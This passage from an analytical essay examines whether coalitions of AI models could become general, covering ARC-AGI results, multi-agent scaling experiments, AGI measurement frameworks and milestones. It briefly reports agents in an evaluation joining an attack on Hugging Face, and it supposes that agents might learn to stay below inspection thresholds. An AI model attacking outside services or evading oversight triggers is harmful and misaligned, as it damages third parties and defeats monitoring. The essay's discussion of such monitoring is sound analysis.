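A system built from several companies' models was more accurate than any of its members and the best commercial product of the day, but at about 20 times the cost of GPT-5.2. This advantage was shown on only one kind of puzzle. The system also scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set that Land had not used during development, but that test has the same format.

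### How much did the mixture of companies add?

Land published an analysis of a run on public tasks containing 167 questions. At least one candidate answer was right on 144 of them, or 86 per cent, and the complete system got 128 right. Land estimates that the judges got seven more questions right than a majority vote would have, and they got one more by piecing together a correct answer from several wrong ones. A majority vote would therefore have got about 120, which suggests that most of the system's advantage came from making many varied attempts and less from choosing well among them.

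The judges passed over a correct candidate on 17 questions, about a tenth of the total, so a better orchestrator could have raised the score without any improvement in the models. In the examples for one task, water flows downwards. The test grid adds walls that block it, which the examples never showed. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers.

The variety came at least partly from presenting the task in different ways. Among 130 questions for which Land had all 29 candidates, programs alone solved seven, pictures alone solved six and text alone solved two. A single model can work in all three ways, so these figures do not show that models from a second or third company were needed.

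To find out, Land would have had to remove one company's models and run the whole system again, but he did not because each full run cost about $2,400. His informal observations are mixed. Opus was the only model to solve several tasks from text, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 succeeded on different tasks when they worked from pictures. But Opus's programs and picture-based answers mostly repeated what the other models could do, so he dropped them. A panel of judges from the three companies also did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2.

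The system was a coalition by the definition used so far, but GPT-5.2 produced almost three-quarters of the candidates and made all the final choices. Twenty-nine candidates from GPT-5.2 alone might have done nearly as well.

Relying on other companies also caused practical problems. For the official run, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI keeps no data. This disabled GPT-5.2's tools, so the candidates that wrote programs could no longer run and correct them. In the public run, 84 per cent of Land's requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. He suspects that similar failures explain why the official run cost twice the public run's $19.69 per task.

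### How long the lead lasted

On 12 February, nine days after the announcement, an upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, which ARC Prize verified, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1 per cent for $0.96 per task, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports, and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 69.2 per cent for $3.47. By July, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90 per cent at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

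The official test has only 120 tasks, so chance alone could explain the four-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Land's system. Gemini cost about a fortieth as much as Land's system, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Land had submitted his system on 15 December, so the nine-day figure understates its lead, which lasted about two months from that date. He had spent several months building the system with help from AI tools, and he added the newest models shortly before submitting it. That was much faster than the four years IBM's team spent on Watson, but the next general models arrived in less time than he would have needed to repeat the work.

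New models can also improve the composite systems that use them. Poetiq reported 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after switching to GPT-5.2, though this was the company's own figure, not an official score. Land expects new models to improve his design too, but he also expects the gap between the group and its best member to narrow. The gap has to narrow on this test, because a group can't add much to a model that already scores over 90 per cent.

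Deep Think may also be a composite system, which complicates the comparison. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes its results to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once, and its 45.1 per cent score involved running code. If parallel reasoning means that several copies of a model work separately and another step picks among their answers, Deep Think resembles Land's system, though it would still be one company's product rather than a coalition.

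Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore better evidence that an ordinary model caught up. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that it used roughly as many tokens as its predecessor on a broad set of other tests and scored much higher, so most of its improvement on those tests probably came from a better model rather than longer reasoning. In this contest, single developers matched an outside composite within months and at much lower cost, which counts against the idea that a coalition will become general first.

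### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. The models often recognised what an action had just done but failed to turn it into a general rule. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent.

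OpenAI's researchers suspected the harness was part of the problem. Their *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

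OpenAI changed both settings and ran the public games again. Its harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long, a process called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that loses its plan after every move has to work out the game again each time.

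François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, he would allow general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

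ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for both. Some of the figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each complete run to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

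| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both are at maximum. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the model's improvement.

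ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter lets a developer use memory features designed for its own model, so a higher score may reflect better features, a better model or both. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. This is disputable, because human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter is probably the better guide to what a product can do in actual use.

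Adding a memory feature to a model does not create a coalition, because the feature is ordinary software and not an AI system, but it can still be decisive. On the tests ARC Prize ran, Astra reached 90 per cent only when it had the Provider Adapter's memory features. Tracking only the model, or only its Standard score, would have badly underestimated what the whole system could do.

There may be substitutes for OpenAI's version. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, while official testing gave 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and shouldn't be compared directly with the official scores. More software doesn't always improve results. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in its 2026 competition got its best score with all its extra software turned off.

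ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat, predict patrol movements and check those predictions against what happened. One general model therefore produced its own specialised components during the game. A model that can do this has less need for specialists from other developers. Drexler's development services would work in much the same way.

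These results do not make Astra an AGI, as ARC Prize also says. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside a benchmark.

### Groups of agents on an equal budget

Land's system made many more attempts than a single model would, so its score does not separate the effect of combining models from that of making more attempts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects by giving single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and group design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

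In the main experiments, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. The groups had four designs:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
- Decentralised: three agents debate with one another and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to one another.

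The results depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the models, they were:

| Test | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
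| PlanCraft (crafting items in *Minecraft*) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The gain was by far the largest in financial research. A single agent looked up news and company filings one after another and did not search widely enough. In a centralised group, one agent covered the news, another the filings and a third the effects on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This result supports Tomašev and colleagues' choice of a financial report as their example of work that suits a group.

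On PlanCraft, by contrast, groups of agents did worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the grid and crafted the item. A centralised group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. Messages between the agents used up tokens that could have gone on reasoning, and each message passed on only part of what its sender knew. Ngo's objection to Drexler, that some tasks are hard to divide, applies here.

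Averaged over all six tests, the decentralised groups succeeded on 47.7 per cent of tasks, the single agents on 46.6 per cent and the independent groups on 37.0 per cent. Separate attempts are useful mainly when something can recognise the good ones. Land succeeded with candidates that worked independently, but his judges compared them and chose among them, while nothing in Kim and colleagues' independent design caught mistakes.

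Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics don't justify that description. The term that measures whether extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do well had a p-value of 0.004 in the simple analysis, but 0.105 after they allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The result that held up in this stricter analysis is that groups, too, tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well.

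The ceiling may still be real, since on the two software benchmarks it correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether groups would help. But six benchmarks are too few to tell whether groups fail because single agents are already good or because the work is hard to divide, and both were true of PlanCraft.

The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but 4,800 tokens is very little for a difficult job. An equal split among an orchestrator and three agents would give each only 1,200. Developers often use groups so that they can put more tokens into a problem than one agent could use well. These experiments test whether it helps to divide a small, fixed budget, and don't measure how much a large group could do with a generous one.

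With newer models, the best groups still outscored single models on the web-search test. GPT-5.2 rose from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent in its best group, Gemini 3 Pro from 36 to 50, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the groups look better than they are, but that probably doesn't fully explain the 14-point gains for the two Gemini models. Kim and colleagues' formula for choosing a design did poorly on these models, because it favoured the hybrid for all three and the hybrid was never the best.

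### Mixing models from different developers

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Mixing in different models can help, but only if they are accurate enough. Suppose that three models vote on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. If the best is right 80 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. If the other two are each right 75 per cent of the time, the majority is right 86 per cent of the time. The majority beats the best model here when the other two are each right more than two-thirds of the time.

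Asking the best model three times is the fairer comparison. If its mistakes were independent across attempts, the majority answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, better than either mixture. If it always repeated its mistakes, the majority answer would still be right 80 per cent of the time. Different developers' models are therefore most useful when they are nearly as good as the best one and fail on different questions. Land's panel of judges may not have met the first condition, because he attributes the success of the three GPT-5.2 judges to that model's greater skill at judging.

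Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment with mixed groups on the web-search test. Only one of their 13 combinations used models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing copies of GPT-5. It got 17 per cent right, about half the score of centralised groups that used only GPT-5 (34 per cent) or only Gemini 2.5 Pro (37 per cent).

The other combinations paired a strong and a weak model from the same company. All the mixed groups with an orchestrator, including the one with models from different companies, did worse than groups made entirely of the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 points. Mixed groups that debated did better than the stronger model's groups by an average of 2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce on 100 questions.

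Even these results are not entirely consistent. Kim and colleagues report 42 per cent for a group in which a weaker Claude model directed stronger ones. In one part of the paper they compare this with 32 per cent for a group made up only of the stronger model, and call it a large gain. Elsewhere they give the comparison figure as 43 per cent, which would make the result a slight loss.

One failed partnership is weak evidence about coalitions in general. Every model received the same instructions, and a team that wanted Gemini and GPT-5 to work together would have adjusted them. The failure does show that combining two strong models is not enough. It does not test the case most favourable to coalitions, in which each member has data, tools or training that the others lack. Three general models with web search complement one another much less than a language model and a laboratory instrument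 do.

### Larger groups

Coordination takes more rounds of reasoning as groups grow. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve implies about seven rounds for a single agent, 69 for a group of six and 157 for a group of ten, though they only tested groups of up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in groups of agents that built web applications. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. The study did not measure the quality of the applications, so groups of eight may not produce the best work.

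Experiments with fewer than a dozen agents are a poor guide to what hundreds might do together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, but they were all one developer's agents, so it is not an example of a coalition across developers.

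## Scales and milestones for a system with many parts

Johan Land's system has an official score because he submitted it as one entry and ARC Prize tested it on one kind of puzzle. A network of agents from many companies might have nobody to submit it, and a puzzle score would not show whether the network was general. Researchers have proposed broader scales, but anyone using them must first decide whether to score a model, a product with its tools, or a whole group.

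### Grades for performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A system is Emerging if it does about as well as an unskilled person, Competent if it matches the median skilled adult, Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. To earn a grade as a general AI, it has to reach that standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the best language models wrote short essays at a Competent level but did worse on most other tasks, so they were Emerging AGIs on this scale.

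The scale can include systems with many parts because one of its principles is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Morris and colleagues list Watson as a Competent Narrow AI and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay, as "General Non-AI". Mechanical Turk is the entry most like a coalition because it can handle a very wide range of tasks that no single worker could, but its ability comes from people.

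A coalition would probably gain breadth one field at a time, but the scale has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their proposal as a criticism of the two-way split. With five levels, an observer could at least see a coalition getting broader before it became general.

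Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a general AI must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people are inconsistent too. Proving that a system falls short is easier, because testers only need to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. With a coalition, though, someone could respond to each failure by connecting another specialist. This may be legitimate, since companies also fill gaps by hiring. But if testers keep finding new failures as fast as engineers can connect new specialists, the coalition is not yet general. The proposed "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, would help to show whether this is happening.

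Another principle is to judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, so a developer who holds back an AGI for legal or safety reasons has still built one. This is sensible for a single model but ambiguous for a coalition. Suppose four services on the market could together do most cognitive work, but nobody has connected them. The principle could mean that AGI arrived when the fourth service went on sale, or that it arrives only when someone makes the four work together. The second reading seems better because integration can take years and can fail, as IBM's early attempts with Watson did.

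### Profiles of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides this thinking into ten abilities, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

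| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

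These scores are from October 2025 and describe models that newer ones have replaced, but they illustrate why a system's own total is a poor guide to what it would add as a partner. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every row, so a perfect router between the two would still score 57, the same as GPT-5 alone. A program that earned full marks for vision and none for anything else would score only 10 by itself, yet it could raise GPT-5's total to 63.

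It is less clear whether Hendrycks and colleagues would give GPT-5 credit for an ability supplied by an added part. They warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, developers put whole collections of documents into a model's working memory because it cannot store long-term memories, and they connect it to a search engine because its recall is unreliable. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a memory system might be a module, such as one that keeps adjusting the model's weights. So an added part can count if it supplies the missing ability rather than working around its absence.

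That line would be hard to draw in a coalition. One of the sample questions asks about the main conflict in a film the user showed the AI last weekend. If a separate agent kept records of everything the group saw, the group could answer correctly, and an examiner who saw only the answer would mark it correct. One objection to workarounds is that they break down when a job involves weeks of accumulated context. A longer test would reveal this without any rule about what kind of part may supply the memory.

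Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also criticizes the equal weights, objecting that a system could score 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another.

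The choice of average can greatly change how important a component looks. Suppose GPT-5, which scores zero for storing memories, gained a partner with full marks for that ability. The arithmetic mean of the system's ten ability scores would rise from 57 to 67 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero if any score is zero, so the same partner would raise it from 0 to 61 per cent. The geometric mean suits a job that needs every ability, while the arithmetic mean suits a collection of separate jobs that each need one.

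*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing its ten domains in advance, so nobody can drop the hard ones after seeing the results. It also notes that breadth here means covering the domains, not succeeding in unfamiliar conditions. Coverage is the easiest thing for a collection of specialists to supply.

### Testing the system as a whole

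In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory and reasoning. Two of these, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the others to work together. Testers would compare an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report its percentile on each faculty instead of a single total.

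Well below half of people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would, but the true share is surely larger because human abilities tend to be correlated. A group could beat the median on all ten with a different member for each faculty, except on the two composite faculties, where members would have to cooperate.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools and modules, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and a test of the bare model would not show how the product performs. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the tools and modules around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A history test also stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants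 the same tools.

"Built-in" works well for a product that one company sells, but less well for an agent that can hire any service it finds, because the boundary of that system depends on the job. A workable rule would be to count whatever the system can find and use without human help, within a stated budget and time limit. Testers would have to repeat the test as new services appeared. The framework is also still a plan for measurement, since good tests are largely missing for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows).

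### Time horizons and a single capability number

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Testers could run a group of agents on METR's tasks, and the group's result might be very different from any member's.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-hour job, and the chance halves with every further hour. It would have a 0.4 per cent chance of finishing an eight-hour job. Splitting the job into one-hour pieces for eight copies of the model would leave the chance at 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent. But if a checker catches every failed piece and each piece can be attempted up to five times, a piece has a 97 per cent chance of success and the whole job 78 per cent. The group's horizon, the length of job it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing, would be about 22 hours, while the model's own horizon would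 still be one hour. Each piece would take about two attempts on average.

Breadth is harder to measure with a time horizon. A project that needs both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer has no natural completion time for one person, since hardly anyone could do it alone. Testers could add up the hours of a human team, but that would be a different measure from the one METR uses for software tasks. A network could also come to cover many more fields while its time horizon on software stayed the same.

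Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and groups its benchmarks under coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted the following equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

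score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Watson used to turn its scores into a confidence. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Under this equation, a model with a higher *C* does better on every benchmark, so a router could never gain by sending a task to a weaker model. The equation therefore leaves out the main advantage of a coalition. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, but chose it for simplicity. The equation still fits fairly well, explaining about 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

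Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call these errors weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. They are also weak evidence that a group containing both companies' models could beat either company's models alone.

An exaggerated example shows how much such differences could matter. Two coding benchmarks and two image benchmarks all have difficulty 2 and α = 1. Model A scores 73 per cent on coding and 27 per cent on images, and model B does the opposite. The equation gives each model a capability of 2. A router that always chose the better model would score 73 per cent on all four benchmarks, which corresponds to a capability of 3. Frontier models in the original data improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the router's gain of 1 unit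 would equal nearly two years of progress. The real differences between companies' models are probably much smaller.

The index and the time horizon mostly agree for single models. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, with

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives a time horizon of about three hours. Capability and horizon might not match this way for a group, which could handle more kinds of tasks without handling longer ones, or the reverse.

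In principle, the index could list a coalition as a single "model". Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks, so someone would have to pay to run the whole coalition on each one. Companies do this for their own products, but a network that forms in a market has no owner with a reason to do it.

### What routing alone can change

Consider three systems with the following scores out of ten:

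| System | Language | Mathematics | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 2 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.7 |

Suppose each task needs only one of the three abilities, and all three kinds are equally common. A router that chooses at random gives the group an average of 4.8, slightly worse than B alone. Now let *q* be the chance that the router picks the right specialist, with its mistakes split evenly between the other two. The group's average is

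9*q* + (8/3)(1 − *q*).

The group scores 7.7 if the router is right 80 per cent of the time, and 9 if it is always right. The group overtakes B once the router is right about 37 per cent of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

The group goes from mediocre to excellent even though no component improves. Monthly tests of A, B and C individually would show the same averages throughout. If generality required a score of 8 in most domains, the group would become general while each member remained narrow.

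Better routing also increases the benefit of improving the components, and vice versa. Raising each specialist's best score from 9 to 10 adds 0.3 points to the group's average when routing is random, but a full point when it is perfect.

The example leaves out, among other things, that many real tasks need several abilities at once, such as reading a chart in a French report and working out a growth rate. If each score is a chance of success out of ten, so that a 9 means 90 per cent, and all three abilities have to succeed, the best single member, B, would manage this task only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a group that gave each step to the right specialist.

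That figure assumes perfect hand-offs between the specialists. If each of the two hand-offs conveys everything the next system needs 90 per cent of the time, the group's success rate drops to 59 per cent. A single general model that scored 8 on all three abilities would need no hand-offs and would succeed 51 per cent of the time, so it would do better than the group if hand-offs worked less than about 84 per cent of the time. On the simpler tasks, the general model also does better if the router is right less than about 84 per cent of the time (the match is a coincidence).

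Some of these errors are hard to notice, like the misread units in the financial report. The lack of shared memory causes other problems. If a user told A on Monday that the company had changed its accounting year, C would not have that information when it interpreted a chart on Tuesday. A benchmark of unrelated questions would never reveal this problem.

The averages also ignore cost. Sending every task to all three systems would remove the need for a router, if something could recognise the best answer, but it would roughly triple the cost. A coalition's score therefore means little unless it is reported with a price and a time limit.

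### How anyone would recognise a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for signs of general ability in the group itself. The network should routinely solve tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to count as general. They would also track how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

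Taken literally, the criterion about tasks would miss the three-system group. Each single-ability task the group completes is one that some member could have done alone, though no member has the group's breadth. Land's system would barely qualify. It scored far above any of its members, but in his analysis of 128 correct answers, all but one already appeared among the individual candidates. Recognizing such systems therefore also requires testing whether the group covers more domains than any one member can.

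The condition "cannot solve alone" must also specify a budget, because a group may succeed only by making more attempts than a single member was allowed. Giving the group and its best member the same budget, as Kim and colleagues did, would avoid this mistake.

The rate of new collaborations is harder to interpret. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs, and vastly more groups of three or four, so nobody could test them all. Observers would see only the combinations that someone had a reason to try. The rate could also rise because more agents had joined the market, even if they worked together no better than before.

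Looking for stable clusters of agents could produce both false positives and false negatives. Two agents that process a company's payroll every night form a permanent, busy cluster with little intelligence. A loose market might have general ability even if its members work with different partners on every job. Tomašev and colleagues note that methods for finding clusters in human social networks would need adapting because agents, unlike people, can delete themselves, make copies of themselves or create new agents to act for them. They suggest giving more weight to what the agents can do and how well their skills fit together.

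Clusters may be more useful as a reason to investigate further. Monitoring could flag a group that becomes more coordinated and gains resources while its problem-solving suddenly improves. Any one of these changes could have an innocent explanation, but all three together would be harder to dismiss.

### Why arrival may have no date

If a patchwork AGI emerges gradually, as Tomašev and colleagues think possible, no single event will mark its arrival. Suppose a network can do 60 per cent of cognitive tasks and gains 1.5 percentage points a month. An observer who requires 80 per cent would announce AGI after about 13 months, and one who requires 90 per cent would announce it after 20. Their dates would differ by more than half a year even if they agreed on every measurement.

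A single model has a release date and stays the same between versions, but a network changes whenever a member joins, leaves or raises its price. It might pass a test in March and fail it in April because one company withdrew a service. It can also have abilities for months before anyone gives it a task that reveals them. For these reasons, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking how fast collective ability grows as well as whether it has crossed a threshold.

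Either approach needs data that nobody now collects across companies. In the financial-report example, A's developer could see the request and the final summary, while the other three companies would each see only their own part. To apply the criteria, an observer would need a record of which agents worked on each job, what they sent one another, whether the result was correct, and what each could have done alone.

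Tomašev and colleagues propose much of this for a controlled market. Every agent, including any that other agents helped create, would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. A tamper-resistant ledger would record transactions and decisions, and standard logs would include prompts and tool use. These measures would show which agent did what, but finding out what each could have done alone would take separate tests.

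The market is still only a proposal, and agents that work outside it would leave no entries in its ledger. Agents inside it might also learn to stay just below any threshold that triggered an inspection. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to be hidden and to change over time, as in a financial audit. Hiding and changing the triggers makes sense for enforcement, but outsiders can't check a trend if they don't know how the inspectors measured it.

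### Naming the milestones in advance

Even if the arrival of general AI has no clear date, researchers might agree beforehand on signs that it is getting close. In 2012, Sam Adams and colleagues published a roadmap towards human-level AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how researchers discuss AGI, compares such efforts with Morris and colleagues' levels, because both try to give researchers a common language for comparing results. Unlike a scale, a roadmap also suggests an order in which abilities might appear.

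Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, proposed a shorter list in 2022. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he asked for a single system that could do at least three of five tasks, one of which was making coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had suggested. Requiring a single system prevents someone from putting three unrelated programs behind one menu and claiming to have passed, but it might also exclude a coalition whose members work together. Tasks that need several abilities at once would separate these two cases better than a limit on the number of systems.

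Hendrycks and colleagues also named obstacles they expected to keep any AI's score below 100 for at least another year. Their list included abstract reasoning of the kind ARC-AGI puzzles test, an intuitive grasp of physics, spatial memory, hallucinations (confident false statements), and learning continually from experience. They published the list in October 2025, so part of it can now be compared with events.

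AI systems reached the reasoning milestone quickly. By July 2026, a general model had scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Progress on learning from experience is less clear. Memory features in the harness greatly increased scores on ARC-AGI-3, but they preserved a model's reasoning during a game and did not give it lasting new skills. *A Definition of AGI* would probably class this as a workaround, but someone who looked only at the scores might have mistaken it for a solution.

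Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested a more systematic method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They would ask experts which advances make others possible, and combine the answers into a map with arrows from each advance to those it enables. An advance with many arrows leading out of it is a good candidate for a "canary", or early warning. For example, if experts thought flexible memory would make long-term planning, continual learning and sustained conversation possible, progress in memory would deserve close attention.

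Such a map records which advances experts believe depend on which others, but progress can come by another route. In 2007, an expert on question answering could reasonably have drawn an arrow from better parsing to better answers, since Watson's components relied heavily on its parser. Language models later answered questions without a separate parser, and anyone waiting for a breakthrough in parsing would have missed the change. The same expert would have had little reason to draw an arrow from machine translation to general AI, although the transformer came from machine translation research.

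If planning requires memory, a single system has to acquire memory before it can plan, but a planning agent in a coalition can buy memory from someone else. The arrow from memory to planning then shows what must be available on the market rather than what any one laboratory must develop first. Two advances that experts expected years apart could become useful at the same time, when somebody connects them.

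Even a well-chosen milestone may be weak evidence that AGI is near. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that AGI is less than five years away. The milestone would have a 90 per cent chance of occurring by now if AGI were that close, and a 60 per cent chance if it were further away. Seeing the milestone should then raise the observer's estimate only to 27 per cent. If the 60 per cent figure were 10 per cent instead, the estimate would rise to 69 per cent. Good early-warning milestones are therefore advances that would be unlikely unless general AI were close. A score that engineers can reach with a harness built for one benchmark doesn't meet that condition.

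A set of milestones designed for coalitions would cover the connections between systems as well as the systems themselves. One milestone would be an orchestrator that can correctly use an unfamiliar specialist system without an engineer's help. Another would be cutting the time needed to add a new system from months to days, so that the coalition could use a specialist before general models caught up with it.

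## Laws that set thresholds for single models

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, and researchers still disagree about how to measure general ability. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have therefore used training compute, which is easier to measure. Their laws set compute thresholds above which a developer has extra duties, and some proposed treaties would ban training above a limit. Each threshold applies to one model at a time, so a very capable coalition might not contain a single model that crosses it.

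### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a trained network. A system is a product, such as a chatbot with a search tool, that combines one or more models with other software. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently.

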